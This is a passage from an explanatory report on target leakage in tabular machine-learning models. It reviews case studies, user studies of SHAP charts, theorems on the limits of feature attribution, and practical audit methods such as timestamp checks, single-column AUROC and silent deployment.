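|---|---|
| Score, answers and personal details | 1.000 |
| Answers and personal details | 0.946 |
| Personal details only | 0.766 |

Ben Ammar and Karamti call the rule for the older group approximate, but a perfect result on the combined data suggests that it is exact too, with a different cut-off. For example, the label might require a score above 6, and the 1,076 people might all have scored exactly 6. Removing the score lowered the AUROC to 0.946, which is harder to explain. If the score were always the sum of the ten answers, even a logistic regression could learn to add them up, so the answers and scores in the data may not always match.

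This leak is hard to find by asking when each column becomes available, because a parent fills in the questionnaire before the model makes its prediction. The fault is in the label, which is the result of that same questionnaire. The model uses the answers to predict a result that can be calculated by adding up the score.

The researchers did not compute SHAP values for the models that used the answers. A chart of those models would probably list the ten questions, and a specialist would have little reason to object, because the questionnaire's designers chose them to detect autism. The water-quality data had the same kind of fault, because the grades came from a rule applied to the inputs. However, Neji and colleagues found air measurements at the top of that chart, which look out of place in an explanation of water quality.

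The SHAP chart that the researchers computed, for a model using only personal details, shows that even a leak-free model's chart can be misread. Age and age group ranked first, and being a toddler pushed predictions towards autism. Age also indicates which dataset a person came from, and the label was positive for 69% of the toddlers but only 30% of the older group. A reader might mistake this difference between datasets for a fact about child development. Predicting from the dataset alone would give an AUROC of about 0.61.

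Removing age group lowered the AUROC from 0.766 to 0.694, and also removing age lowered it to 0.536, close to guessing. Within the toddler data, personal details gave an AUROC of only 0.615. Ben Ammar and Karamti therefore warn against interpreting the age effect as biological.

### Blood-pressure drugs that predict high blood pressure

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of Incident Hypertension Within the Next Year*, trained XGBoost on the health records of 823,627 people from across Maine. The model used one year of a person's records to predict whether they would receive a first diagnosis of hypertension the following year. It reached an AUROC of 0.870 when tested on 680,810 people's records from the next year. The researchers report that earlier models reached between 0.71 and 0.81. The model was already in use in Maine when the paper appeared.

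The training procedure selected 169 of 15,280 candidate columns, and 98 of those 169 recorded prescriptions. An appendix listed the 80 most important columns. Five of the top six were lisinopril, hydrochlorothiazide, enalapril, amlodipine and losartan, all common drugs for high blood pressure.

Ye and colleagues excluded anyone with an earlier recorded diagnosis of hypertension. However, this would not remove patients who already took one of these drugs but had no recorded diagnosis, the same problem that Grout and colleagues found in their hypertension data. The leak was on the list in the appendix, but the paper's main text discusses other predictors, such as age, diabetes, heart disease, mental illness and income.

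Critics pointed this out in a letter the journal published in 2021 and asked for the AUROC after a correction. According to the journal, the paper's corresponding author did not respond to an invitation to reply. The exchange produced no estimate of how much the drugs had contributed.

There is a reasonable argument for keeping the drug columns. Doctors also prescribe lisinopril for heart failure and amlodipine for angina, so a prescription doesn't prove that a patient has hypertension. People with heart disease are more likely to develop hypertension, so a reader who thinks of the drugs as signs of heart disease could accept all five.

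Privacy rules had blocked the mental health diagnoses in the Maine data, so Ye and colleagues used psychiatric prescriptions as proxies for them. Applying the same reasoning to lisinopril would have raised the question of whether patients taking it had undiagnosed or unrecorded hypertension.

Later models are only a rough guide to performance without the leak. *Predicting new cases of hypertension in Swedish primary care* reports an AUROC of about 0.75 for three-year predictions, and *Machine Learning Prediction of Incident Hypertension in Australian Men* reports about 0.77 for ten-year predictions. But the Swedish study compared patients with people of the same age and sex, so its model could not gain from age. In Maine, 59% of people in the test data were under 35, and few people that young develop hypertension. Among those aged 65 and over, the Maine model's AUROC was only 0.744. Differences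 in age may therefore explain much of the gap between the studies.

The clinician who reviewed Grout and colleagues' hypertension model did recognise blood-pressure drugs as a leak. Both cases involve the same kind of column, so a column's name alone can't determine whether people catch the leak.

### Eleven data scientists and a peak at age 38

Published papers rarely record what someone thought while reading a chart. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched data scientists work with a model whose data contained planted faults. The researchers chose the faults after interviewing six practitioners about common problems.

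Eleven data scientists at a large technology company received data from the 1994 American census, a model trained to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, a set of charts and a short tutorial. Five had a LightGBM model with SHAP charts. The other six had a generalised additive model, a "glass-box" model that adds up a separate effect for each column, so its charts show directly how it makes predictions.

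One of the faults was a leak. For 10% of the people with high incomes, the researchers replaced the recorded age with 38, the average age in the data. This imitates a common way of filling in missing values, except that only high earners had values missing. Suppose a quarter of all people have high incomes, and 2.5% of people really are 38 and earn about as much as everyone else. The false ages would add another 2.5%, all high earners, so about 62% of the people listed as 38 would have high incomes. In real use, the missing ages would not depend on income, so this signal would disappear.

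A bar chart of column importance could not reveal this fault, because age legitimately predicts income and should have a long bar anyway. But the participants also had plots of the effect of each age, which showed a sharp peak at 38. The table shows how many people noticed each problem.

| Problem | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| False ages of 38 for some high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Two columns recording the same education level | 3 of 11 |
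| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Three different names for federal employment | 1 of 11 |
| Data from 1994 may not suit present-day predictions | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty wrong predictions are too few to guide improvements | 8 of 11 |

The two education columns test whether people notice redundancy, which can make a leak look unimportant by splitting its importance score between columns. Eight of the eleven participants missed the redundancy, although the researchers asked about each column separately.

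The scoring was generous, giving participants credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, or for asking for more tests, and the questions directed them to the affected columns. Participants were nevertheless fairly confident. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 on average and the reasonableness of the explanations at 5.0.

Some participants saw the peak and explained it away. One remarked, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on age, found that it agreed with SHAP and concluded that there was no problem. But the test and the chart used the same altered ages, so their agreement was no evidence that the ages were right.

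With only eleven participants, the detection rates are very uncertain. Four out of eleven is 36%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 69%. Most participants also did not know the dataset and had no stake in the model. People might examine their own data more carefully, but a researcher would not usually be there to ask them about the one column that contains a fault.

### How people reacted to scrambled charts

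Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and models. About half saw the real charts. The rest saw charts with the column names rearranged so that the least important columns appeared most important and vice versa. An audit based on plausibility should work well here, since the scrambled ranking made no sense.

The scrambled charts made people less confident that the model was reasonable, but not significantly more likely to voice suspicions about the data, the model or the charts, or to rate the model as less ready for use. Across the whole survey, about two thirds of participants rated the model as ready, 14.2% were neutral and 18.3% gave low ratings.

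Many participants found reasons to believe the charts they saw. One person shown a scrambled SHAP chart described a married, white, college-educated employee and wrote that a high income for this person "makes actual sense". Another, shown a real chart, accepted that being widowed predicts a high income, reasoning that widowed people are more likely to inherit.

Only 1.9% of participants accurately explained what the score on the overall importance chart represented, and another 1.9% explained it in part. About 48% just repeated the axis title, and the remaining 48% did not understand it. Participants read the glass-box charts more accurately than the SHAP charts, and were more sceptical of the model when the glass-box charts were scrambled.

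People with more machine learning experience were somewhat better at reading the charts and less willing to deploy the model. But experience correlated only weakly with confidence in the explanations (−0.17) and in the models (−0.27), and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. There were also clear exceptions, such as a participant with two months' experience who was worried by the peak in the late thirties, and one with four years' experience who saw no warning signs in a scrambled chart.

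A scrambled chart misrepresents the model, unlike a chart that correctly shows a leak. A leaked feature usually has a real, strong relationship with the outcome, so its place at the top of a chart is easier to justify. If readers rarely object to a nonsensical ranking, they may be even less likely to object to one that looks sensible.

### Later experiments

A controlled experiment found that people can understand a model better without ready-made explanations. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) divided 119 practitioners into five groups and gave them the same census data with two of the earlier faults, the false ages and the duplicate education columns. One group had a standard notebook with links and some code for examining the model, but no explanation tools. The other groups had glass-box or SHAP charts, or interactive tools built on the same methods. Everyone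 answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model.

| Tools | People | Correct answers | Average time (minutes) | Hints opened, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard notebook | 25 | 59% | 19.7 | 3.1 |
| Glass-box charts | 24 | 44% | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| SHAP charts | 25 | 42% | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Interactive glass-box tool | 22 | 41% | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Interactive SHAP tool | 23 | 42% | 4.6 | 3.5 |

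Two of the five options in each question counted as correct, so guessing would score 40% on average. The groups with explanation tools scored barely higher. In the SHAP chart group, 26% of answers were the most accurate option (guessing would give 20%), 55% were one of the three plausible options (60%) and 19% were plainly wrong (20%).

Kaur and colleagues conclude that explanation tools encourage people to settle for a good-enough understanding. The standard notebook required more effort, and its users read more documentation and wrote more code. They also opened about twice as many hints as the groups with static charts, which could have given them an advantage. But the groups with interactive tools opened just as many hints and were no more accurate than the groups with static charts, so the hints alone don't explain the difference.

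The questions mostly tested whether people could interpret the model. One asked which column they would remove, and another asked which ages were most likely to have a high income, where the false peak could mislead them. Participants separately rated how likely the data was to contain each type of planted fault. People who suspected faults tended to answer more questions correctly, but the correlation was only 0.30. Less confident participants also tended to be more accurate. Experience did not make people less likely to settle for a plausible answer.

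*Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) reports a similar but smaller finding in medicine. When the model was wrong, people's confidence in it tended to rise with the amount of explanation it gave. The explanations listed attributes and typical examples rather than SHAP values, and the errors were individual wrong predictions, not leaks.

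None of these studies measured how often experts miss leaks in routine work. That would require giving specialists models from their own field, some with known leaks, and counting how many leaks they found without prompting. The specialists might do better than the study participants because they know how their data are collected and can ask colleagues, or worse because nobody would direct them to the faulty column.

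Better charts may help readers recognise some kinds of fault. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested five explanation tools, including SHAP and LIME, on people without machine-learning expertise. The better people understood a biased model, the less they trusted it, so clear explanations can make readers more critical. A reader can object to a loan decision that depends on gender as soon as they see it, but to object to the respiratory-failure code, they also have to know when the hospital recorded it.

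## How much does a clean chart prove?

A clean chart shows only that no suspicious column has a large score. People often also take it as evidence that the model doesn't depend on a leak and will work in use. But a model can depend on a leaked column that has a low score, and it can fail in use even without a leak.

A leaked feature can have a short bar on the chart for several reasons. Copies of the feature can share its credit, retraining can move the credit to another column, and a dishonest supplier can design the model to hide the leak. An auditor could check for each of these, but some researchers have asked more generally whether attributions can reliably reveal a model's behaviour.

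### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that every complete and linear attribution method, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring certain kinds of model behaviour.

A method is *complete* if a row's scores always add up to the difference between its prediction and the average prediction. It is *linear* if scores add up when models do. If a model is a sum of one-column models $g_1(x_1)+g_2(x_2)+\dots$, each column gets the score it would have in its own one-column model. Together, the two properties determine the score of column $j$ in any such model:

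$$\phi_j=g_j(x_j)-\mathbb{E}\bigl[g_j(X_j)\bigr].$$

The score depends only on the average of $g_j$ and its value at this row. The function can take any values elsewhere, provided the average stays the same.

Suppose a model has one input column, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and we want to explain a row where the value is 0.5. Three possible models have the same score for that row.

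| Model | Prediction at 0.5 | Average prediction | Score at 0.5 | Prediction at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $x$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| $1-x$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |

An auditor who sees only the score can't tell whether a small increase in the column would raise the prediction, lower it or leave it unchanged. Any rule for deciding whether the model responds to the column must treat the first two models alike. If the rule answers "yes" with probability $r$, it is right about the second model with probability $r$ and about the first with probability $1-r$. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would with random guessing. The theorem extends this argument to models with many columns and to scores other than zero.

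The experiments used neural networks. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that repeatedly running a model on chosen inputs can answer a precisely stated question about it better than many complex attribution methods can.

A SHAP bar chart has an advantage in this example because it averages over many rows. The bar is zero for the constant model and 0.25 for each of the other two. The chart can't show which way the prediction moves, but it does show that the column matters, which is what a leak auditor needs to know.

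### Does the result apply to tree models?

The proof assumes that the possible models include ones that can change direction near one row and compensate elsewhere. Continuous functions made of straight pieces can do this, and neural networks can easily produce such functions. Random forests and boosted trees predict in steps, so the theorem does not directly cover them, and the experiments did not include them.

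In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for trees. They start with all the models an auditor considers possible and keep those that match the known prediction for one row. They call an explanation informative if it narrows this set to one that is less able to fit random labels.

By this standard, interventional SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. A row's SHAP values depend only on the average prediction and on the predictions for rows that share at least one value with it. When columns are continuous, rows rarely share an exact value. A deep enough tree can therefore fit almost any outcomes for other rows without changing this row's SHAP values.

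SHAP becomes informative if the auditor knows that the tree has at most $K$ levels and there are enough rows. The proof uses at least $2^K$ rows, which is only 64 for a six-level tree. But a boosted model might add up 500 such trees, and rewriting it as a single tree could take 3,000 levels, so the guarantee has no practical value there. Boosting one-level trees doesn't avoid the problem either. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is also uninformative for models that add up a separate, arbitrarily deep tree for each column, and a sum of enough one-level trees can reproduce any such model.

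Both results for trees assume continuous columns, so they don't cover a table of yes/no diagnosis codes. They are also about the explanation of a single row, while an auditor usually has explanations for thousands of rows.

### A bar of zero for a column the model uses

Even averaging SHAP values over every row can miss a column the model uses. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) construct a model that clearly depends on a column whose interventional SHAP value is zero in every real row.

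A small hospital example works the same way. Suppose that on the day patients are admitted to a ward for the very ill, a model predicts which of them will die within a year. One column records where each patient went after discharge, which is a leak. A second column equals 1 if that destination is missing.

| Share of patients | Destination | Missing flag | Prediction | SHAP value of destination | SHAP value of flag |
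|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Home | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.30 |
| 10% | Hospice | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | +0.30 |
| 80% | Not recorded | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Only the destination separates the patients at 0.20 from those at 0.80, yet its bar has zero length. This happens because of the model's predictions for impossible rows. The model outputs 0.05 if the flag is 1 and the destination is hospice, 0.95 if the flag is 1 and the destination is home, and 0.50 if the flag is 0 and there is no destination.

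If SHAP reveals a hospice patient's destination before the flag, it fills in the flag from other patients, 80% of whom have a 1. The average prediction becomes $0.2(0.80)+0.8(0.05)=0.20$, a fall of 0.30. Revealing the destination after the flag raises the prediction from 0.50 to 0.80, so the two changes cancel out. On the day of admission nobody has a destination yet, so this model would predict 0.50 for every patient.

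The chart assigns all the credit to the flag here, and the flag's name might lead a reader to the leak. Training is also unlikely to produce the predictions for impossible rows that this example needs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found their example by optimisation, so it shows that a zero bar proves nothing by itself, but not how often such cases occur.

As a remedy, they also propose shuffling every column independently before computing the SHAP values, so that the average includes the impossible rows. In the hospital example, this raises the destination's bar from zero to 0.06 and lowers the flag's from 0.06 to 0.024. The researchers prove that if a column's SHAP value is zero for every combination of values that shuffling could produce, the model doesn't use the column on any of them. This holds for both trees and neural networks.

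The guarantee is much weaker when a bar is short but not zero. Suppose a model has $d$ columns and predictions between 0 and 1, and one column's bar on the shuffled data is at most $\varepsilon$. Then some function that ignores that column matches the model with an average squared error below $d^2\varepsilon$. With 28 columns and a bar of 0.001, that limit is 0.78. The guarantee adds nothing here, because a function that always outputs 0.5 has a squared error of at most 0.25. With 28 columns, it helps only when the bar is below about 0.0003.

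Even then, the result concerns one column at a time, so it can't rule out a leak that several columns share.

### What the theorems leave open

These theorems show that misleading models exist, but not that ordinary training often produces them. Attributions have also revealed real leaks, including the blood-pressure drugs in the hypertension data and the doctor's notes in the paediatric study.

Attributions can also find planted faults. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) trained image classifiers on pictures whose backgrounds revealed the correct label, and the attributions highlighted those backgrounds. The people who saw these explanations were unsure whether the model was reliable but did not reject it outright.

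*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), which presents several models with misleading SHAP scores, quotes the broader defence that researchers use SHAP widely because it has proved effective and has contributed to discoveries in science, engineering and business. However, we can't work out from these successes how many leaks SHAP misses, because an audit that misses a leak usually looks like an audit of a sound model, whereas finding one may lead to a publication.

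The successful audits and the theorems are compatible. When a chart shows a suspicious column, the auditor can investigate that column, and the finding no longer depends on the chart. A clean chart gives the auditor nothing to investigate, so the auditor has to rely on the method's general ability to detect leaks.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then querying the model directly. For a leak, the question might be how much the predictions change when a column takes the value it will have in real use. *XAudit* (2022) studies this kind of audit for linear classifiers and decision trees. An auditor sends rows to a model to find out whether it is sensitive to a particular column. The paper finds that explanations vary greatly in how much they help, and that in the worst case, those from Anchors add no information beyond the predictions.

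### A model without a leak can still fail

Even if an auditor has established that the model uses no leaked column, its measured accuracy may be too high, for instance because some patients appear in both the training and test data. The model may also rely on a feature that is available at prediction time but means something different in other settings.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a neural network that relied on the type of scanner to detect hip fractures. The hospital knows which scanner it used before the model makes a prediction, so this isn't a leak. But if one scanner happened to serve most of the fracture patients, the model could pass a perfect leak audit and still perform worse in a hospital that assigns patients to scanners differently.

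### Turning a clean chart into a probability

A clean chart is still evidence against leakage. The strength of that evidence depends on how often leaky models produce clean charts compared with leak-free ones. The following numbers are illustrative, not measured.

Suppose 30% of models like this one have a leak, and that 40% of leaky models and 90% of leak-free models have clean charts. Out of 1,000 models, 300 have a leak, and 120 of these have clean charts. Of the 700 without a leak, 630 have clean charts. The chance that a model with a clean chart has a leak is therefore

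$$\frac{120}{120+630}=0.16.$$

In this example, a clean chart lowers the chance of a leak from 30% to 16%. A suspicious chart is stronger evidence because it raises the chance to 72%, with leaks in 180 of the 250 models that have suspicious charts.

If several columns usually carry the same leak, so that 80% of leaky models have clean charts, then 240 of the 300 leaky models pass. The chance that a model with a clean chart has a leak becomes $240/870$, or 28%. The auditor has learned almost nothing from the clean chart, because the chance was 30% before checking it. The table shows how the result also depends on this initial chance, assuming throughout that 90% of leak-free models have clean charts.

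| Chance of a leak beforehand | If 10% of leaky models have clean charts | If 40% do | If 80% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 5% | 9% |
| 30% | 5% | 16% | 28% |
| 60% | 14% | 40% | 57% |

To bring a 30% chance down to 5%, a chart would have to expose about 89% of leaks.

The starting probability of a leak should reflect what the auditor already knows. Data entered after the event or an unexpectedly high score would raise it. Ramadan and colleagues found leaked diagnosis codes in about 40% of the single-admission studies they reviewed. Someone auditing a similar model might start at 40%, and a clean chart would lower that to 23% if 40% of leaky models produce clean charts, or to 37% if 80% do.

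A second clean chart helps only to the extent that it can reveal leaks the first one missed. Suppose a SHAP chart and a permutation chart each look clean for 40% of models with a leak and 90% of models without one. If their errors were independent, two clean charts would reduce the chance of a leak from 30% to 8%. But duplicate columns shorten the bars on both charts. If the permutation chart misses every leak that the SHAP chart misses, and the two charts also agree on leak-free models, the chance stays at 16%, the same as after one clean chart.

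### Has anyone measured these rates?

No published study seems to measure how often leaky and leak-free tabular models produce clean SHAP charts. Bin Tareaf and colleagues call target leakage the most common defect in science based on machine learning. They also note that researchers had not used glass-box models to measure how much of a model's behaviour explanation methods recover.

The test with planted leaks by Upendra and colleagues comes closest to answering this question. Its threshold missed many of the planted leaks and flagged 17 columns in runs that had none. But the test covered only five tasks, too few to estimate the rate of missed leaks or false alarms, and it did not involve a person reading a SHAP chart.

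Adebayo and colleagues measured both missed faults and false alarms, but in image models. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, then trained neural networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. They classed a network as relying on the added signal if inserting it into other images changed the network's prediction to that class for more than 85% of them, and as normal if each signal did so for fewer than 10%.

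The attribution methods could detect the tag and the stripes when the researchers knew what to look for, but were less effective for the blur. They also sometimes indicated that a normal network relied on a signal it didn't use. When the researchers compared explanations of images without the added signal, they could not conclusively tell the faulty networks from the normal ones. An auditor faces a similar problem when a leaked flag is so rare that no row in the sample has it.

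The researchers also asked 200 people to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for use. Participants who had not been warned about possible false signals could not detect the fault with any of the explanation methods. Even warned participants benefited only from a method that tests for a concept the user names in advance, and only when the signal was visible. The study did not include SHAP or tabular data, so it does not provide the missing rates.

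Researchers could measure the rates for tabular models by extending the leakage experiments in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* and those by Roth, which measured only the effect on accuracy. A new study could train pairs of leaky and clean models, show specialists their SHAP charts without saying which model had the leak, and count how many charts they accepted. If the true share of leaky models with clean charts were 40%, about 90 independent leaky models would be enough to estimate that share to within 10 percentage points. The sample would need to include duplicated and rare leaks in realistic proportions, because a study of only single, strong leaks would overstate the charts' reliability.

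## Which checks find leaks that attributions miss?

Auditors can check the documentation for when each column's value entered the record, which an attribution chart doesn't show. This check takes staff time but no model, and it covers every column, including those that a chart would rank last. Auditors then test the model for leaks that the documentation doesn't reveal.

### Fixing the moment of prediction

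Ramadan and colleagues advise developers to fix the exact time of prediction in advance. A model that runs "on the day of admission" could run at eight in the morning, when the hospital may know little more than the patient's age and complaint, or at midnight, when the first blood results are in. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* adds that good studies also declare a prediction gap, the time between the prediction and the first outcome that counts. Without a gap, a model may only detect what staff already know. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* gives the example of predicting death when a family has decided to withdraw care and staff disconnect the ventilator.

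The choice of rows can leak too. The same guide warns against using discharge codes to select "cardiac patients", or leaving out patients who died, because a hospital can't do either on the day of admission. Lasko and colleagues describe a subtler case in models that predict sepsis. Developers may use records from admission until onset for patients with sepsis, but records from the whole stay for other patients. Time since admission then helps to reveal the outcome, as does any event that usually happens shortly before discharge. A value can have a correct timestamp and still leak, because the two groups' records end at different points.

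### When did each value enter the record?

A hospital may store several timestamps for one laboratory result. For example, a nurse may take blood on Monday morning and the laboratory may report bacteria in it on Tuesday afternoon. If the historical table files the result under Monday, it appears to be available to a model that predicts on Monday evening. The extraction guide therefore recommends using the time the result entered the system for the model's inputs. It recommends using the time of the blood sample to determine when the outcome occurred, because that better reflects the patient's condition.

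Ramadan and colleagues give the same advice about inputs. They also show that a model can't safely use diagnosis codes just because American hospital records mark them as "present on admission". Coders add this mark after they have coded the diagnoses, so it isn't available on the first day, even though it describes the patient's condition then.

Even a storage time can mislead. The extraction guide notes that it may be the time of the last edit, and that most systems don't keep a full history of changes. It is more dangerous for a table to pair the time of the first entry with the latest value, because a diagnosis revised on day six then looks as if it dates from day one. For values with no recorded time, the guide suggests assuming the latest possible time, such as the end of the stay for diagnosis codes and the end of the day for drug orders.

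Columns that developers calculate from other columns need a code review as well. In *Why Tabular Foundation Models Excel on Relational Data They Have Never Seen* (2026), the researchers had an AI agent write new columns for a set of prediction tasks. They then read the record of its work and asked it to check itself. Two columns turned out to average outcomes over a week that could extend past the moment of prediction. The columns looked safe because the code left out the row being predicted, but it included other outcomes from later in the same week.

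A full review needs clinicians and database staff, since neither group is likely to know both what a value means and when the system saved it. Ramadan and colleagues recommend publishing the result as a short statement of where each type of column comes from and when it becomes available.

### Columns that arrive in time and still leak

*A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) argues that avoiding leaks takes more than the usual "no time machine" rule, and proposes considering the cadence, perspective and applicability of predictions. In the everyday sense of the words, these are three different things to check about a column.

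Cadence concerns how often the model predicts. A blood result from day three is a leak in a model that runs only at admission, but it is a legitimate input if the model runs again on day four. Perspective concerns whose knowledge the model may use, as with the doctor's notes in the paediatric study. Applicability concerns who the prediction is for, which was the problem with the blood-pressure drugs in the hypertension data.

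The framework also includes examples of appropriate label leakage, so a link to the outcome doesn't always disqualify a column. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* separates data that clinicians create, such as diagnoses and prescriptions, from direct measurements of the body. It warns that a model trained on clinician-created data may learn by "looking over the shoulder" of the doctor. Such a model might predict well without giving the doctor any new information.

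Storage times also can't reveal a label that someone calculated from the model's inputs. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found that many studies predicted kidney disease from the laboratory values that define it. The audit routine Ben Ammar and Karamti used on the autism data checks for this first. The auditor writes down the labelling rule, lists the columns that feed it, and counts how often the rule's result matches the label. This takes little time if the rule still exists.

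### Rows and code

It takes little work to look for repeated patients and to check that no patient appears in both the training and test data. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025) presents a tool that scans notebook code for overlap between training and test data, preprocessing that uses both, and repeated use of one test set. Its developers did not measure its detection accuracy separately, but relied on published results for the scanner it is built on. A scan like this can't detect that a hospital fills in a column after discharge, because that information isn't in the code.

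### Training on one column at a time

The simplest test on the data is to train a small model on each column alone and record its AUROC. This test doesn't divide credit among copies of a leak, because each model has only one column. In the example with twelve identical columns, every copy would score as high as a single leaked column.

*Time-Updated Prognostic Modeling in ICU Patients with Documented Coma or Unresponsiveness* (Bogdan, Salim and colleagues, 2026) studied 108 patients in intensive care, 71 of whom died there. One column recorded the highest level of breathing support each patient needed during the first 72 hours.

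| Highest level of support | Died | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary oxygen | 0 | 22 |
| Advanced support without a breathing tube | 1 | 11 |
| Invasive ventilation | 70 | 4 |

These counts give the column an AUROC of 0.94 on its own. Of the 2,627 pairs of a patient who died and a survivor, the column ranks 2,332 correctly and ties on 291, which count as half each. A logistic regression that used the 16 admission columns without this one reached only 0.822. Nobody knows at admission what support a patient will need on day three, though the column may well reflect how ill the patients were, as the researchers suggest.

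It is also worth testing whether missing values predict the outcome. In the same data, 70.4% of the patients who died had a blood-gas measurement at 72 hours, compared with 43.2% of survivors. The presence or absence of that measurement alone predicts death with an AUROC of 0.64.

Checking each column's AUROC can miss rare leaks. In the earlier example, 2% of patients have a flag that raises their risk of death from 2% to 29%. The flag is present in about 23% of the patients who die and 1.5% of those who survive, so its AUROC is only 0.61, while the ordinary blood test from the same example would score about 0.64. An auditor should therefore also compare the death rate for each value of a column, which would clearly show the difference between 29% and 2%.

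Some columns leak only in combination. For example, admission and discharge dates together give the length of stay. Training one model on all the columns from each source table can expose this leak if both dates are in the same table, and it requires only as many models as there are tables. The diagnosis-code experiment was a test of this kind, in which a model trained on one table beat models that used far more of the record. As with single columns, a high score is only a reason to investigate, because a table of vital signs could legitimately predict death well.

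### Removing a whole group and retraining

Dropping one column and retraining reveals little if its copies remain, so the auditor should drop, as a group, every column that might carry the same information. In the autism data, most of the fall in AUROC came only when the ten answers were dropped along with the total score. This check requires training one new model per group and deciding which columns belong in each.

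The result can be hard to interpret, as a study of steam traps shows. Steam traps are valves that drain water from steam pipes while holding back the steam. In *Self-Powered IIoT Steam-Trap Condition Monitoring Using Thermoelectric Energy Harvesting*, Malet, Kong and Aragonés (2026) trained models to sort 6,354 time windows of sensor data into six conditions, such as stuck open or stuck closed. The labels came from rules that combined temperature, sound and how often the valve opened and closed, and no engineer had confirmed them.

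The researchers first removed columns that openly contained the label, earlier predictions or parts of the rules. With the remaining 108 columns, their best model reached a test macro-F1 of 0.8822. After they removed 27 more columns that might reveal the rules, the score fell to 0.4999.

The 27 columns included temperature differences and measures of the valve's cycling. When a trap sticks open, steam flows through and heats the far side, so a small temperature difference is a real sign of a fault. But temperature was also used to create the labels, so the same column could help a model reconstruct the labeling rule. The score would fall in either case. Malet and colleagues therefore treat the result as a measure of how sensitive the model is to its columns, and say it doesn't separate lost signal from lost leakage.

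Removing the 27 columns in smaller groups would show which ones mattered, but not why. The researchers also couldn't compare the labels with the rules, because they no longer had the original thresholds. Independent labels would help most, and the researchers cite an earlier study in which engineers took apart some of the traps they suspected were faulty. If the larger model also beat the smaller one at identifying faults confirmed by disassembly, the extra columns would contain real signal. If its advantage disappeared, those columns had probably helped it copy the rules.

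A small fall in performance after removing a group of columns is also ambiguous, because the group may not have mattered or the remaining columns may still carry its information. An auditor can check for the latter by training a model to predict the removed columns from the rest, although legitimate columns may predict them too.

Removing too many columns can also hurt performance. In one of the event-data tasks that Upendra and colleagues studied, the planted leaks greatly reduced performance, but removing every flagged column recovered little of the loss because some of those columns were useful.

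Retraining shows what a new model could learn from the data, but not how the existing model behaves. To test the existing model, the auditor can leave it unchanged and set every feature in the group to the value it will have in real use.

### Testing on records as they stood

The most realistic test runs the model on later patients, using only the values that were in the system when it would have made its prediction. This can reveal a column that is filled in or updated after that point, even if nobody suspected it, because the column will be blank or hold an earlier value.

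Testing on later data alone isn't enough to find a leak. *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning* (Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos, 2021) notes that the Maine hypertension model passed a test on the following year's records. The test missed the leak because those records contained the same drug columns for the same kind of patient. Saving the records at prediction time wouldn't have exposed it either, because the drugs were already on file.

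The steam-trap study shows how a test on later data can go wrong. The script the researchers recovered sorted the windows by device, then by time, and used the last 15% of the combined list for testing. The two devices contributed 4,932 and 1,422 windows, so all 954 test windows come from whichever device is second in the list. The other device's windows are all in the training data, even though some may be more recent. Two of the six conditions were also reportedly absent from the test data, so the test couldn't show whether the model recognises them.

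If reliable storage times exist, an auditor can rebuild records as they stood at an earlier time. This requires care about when results became available. In *Continuous imputation of blood gas and metabolic panel laboratory values*, for example, models estimating a blood value for a given hour may not use any blood-gas or metabolic results from that hour or the hour before, since those might not have reached the ward yet.

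Without reliable timestamps, the hospital has to run the model silently on new patients, save its inputs and wait for the outcomes. If 2% of patients die, collecting 100 deaths takes about 5,000 admissions. With 100 deaths, an AUROC near 0.85 would have a margin of error of about ±0.05. That is small enough to show that an earlier score of 0.97 was inflated, but too large to detect a difference of 0.002.

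A lower score on new patients doesn't prove there was a leak, because the patients or the hospital's practices may have changed. The auditor can separate these explanations by scoring the same patients twice with the same model, first with the saved inputs and then with their final records:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{final record}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{saved inputs}}.$$

A change in the patients affects both scores, so a large difference between them suggests that staff added or revised values after the prediction. If both scores are equally far below the original one, the drop has another cause, perhaps duplicate rows that inflated the original score.

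### Why shuffling the labels does not clear a column

Another common test is to shuffle the outcomes among the rows, retrain the model and check that its AUROC drops to about 0.5. *PRAISE* (2026), a guide for scientists who don't program, recommends this when a model performs better than expected, and explains that a score well above 0.5 may point to leakage or an error in the procedure. However, a score near 0.5 doesn't show that the columns are free of leaks.

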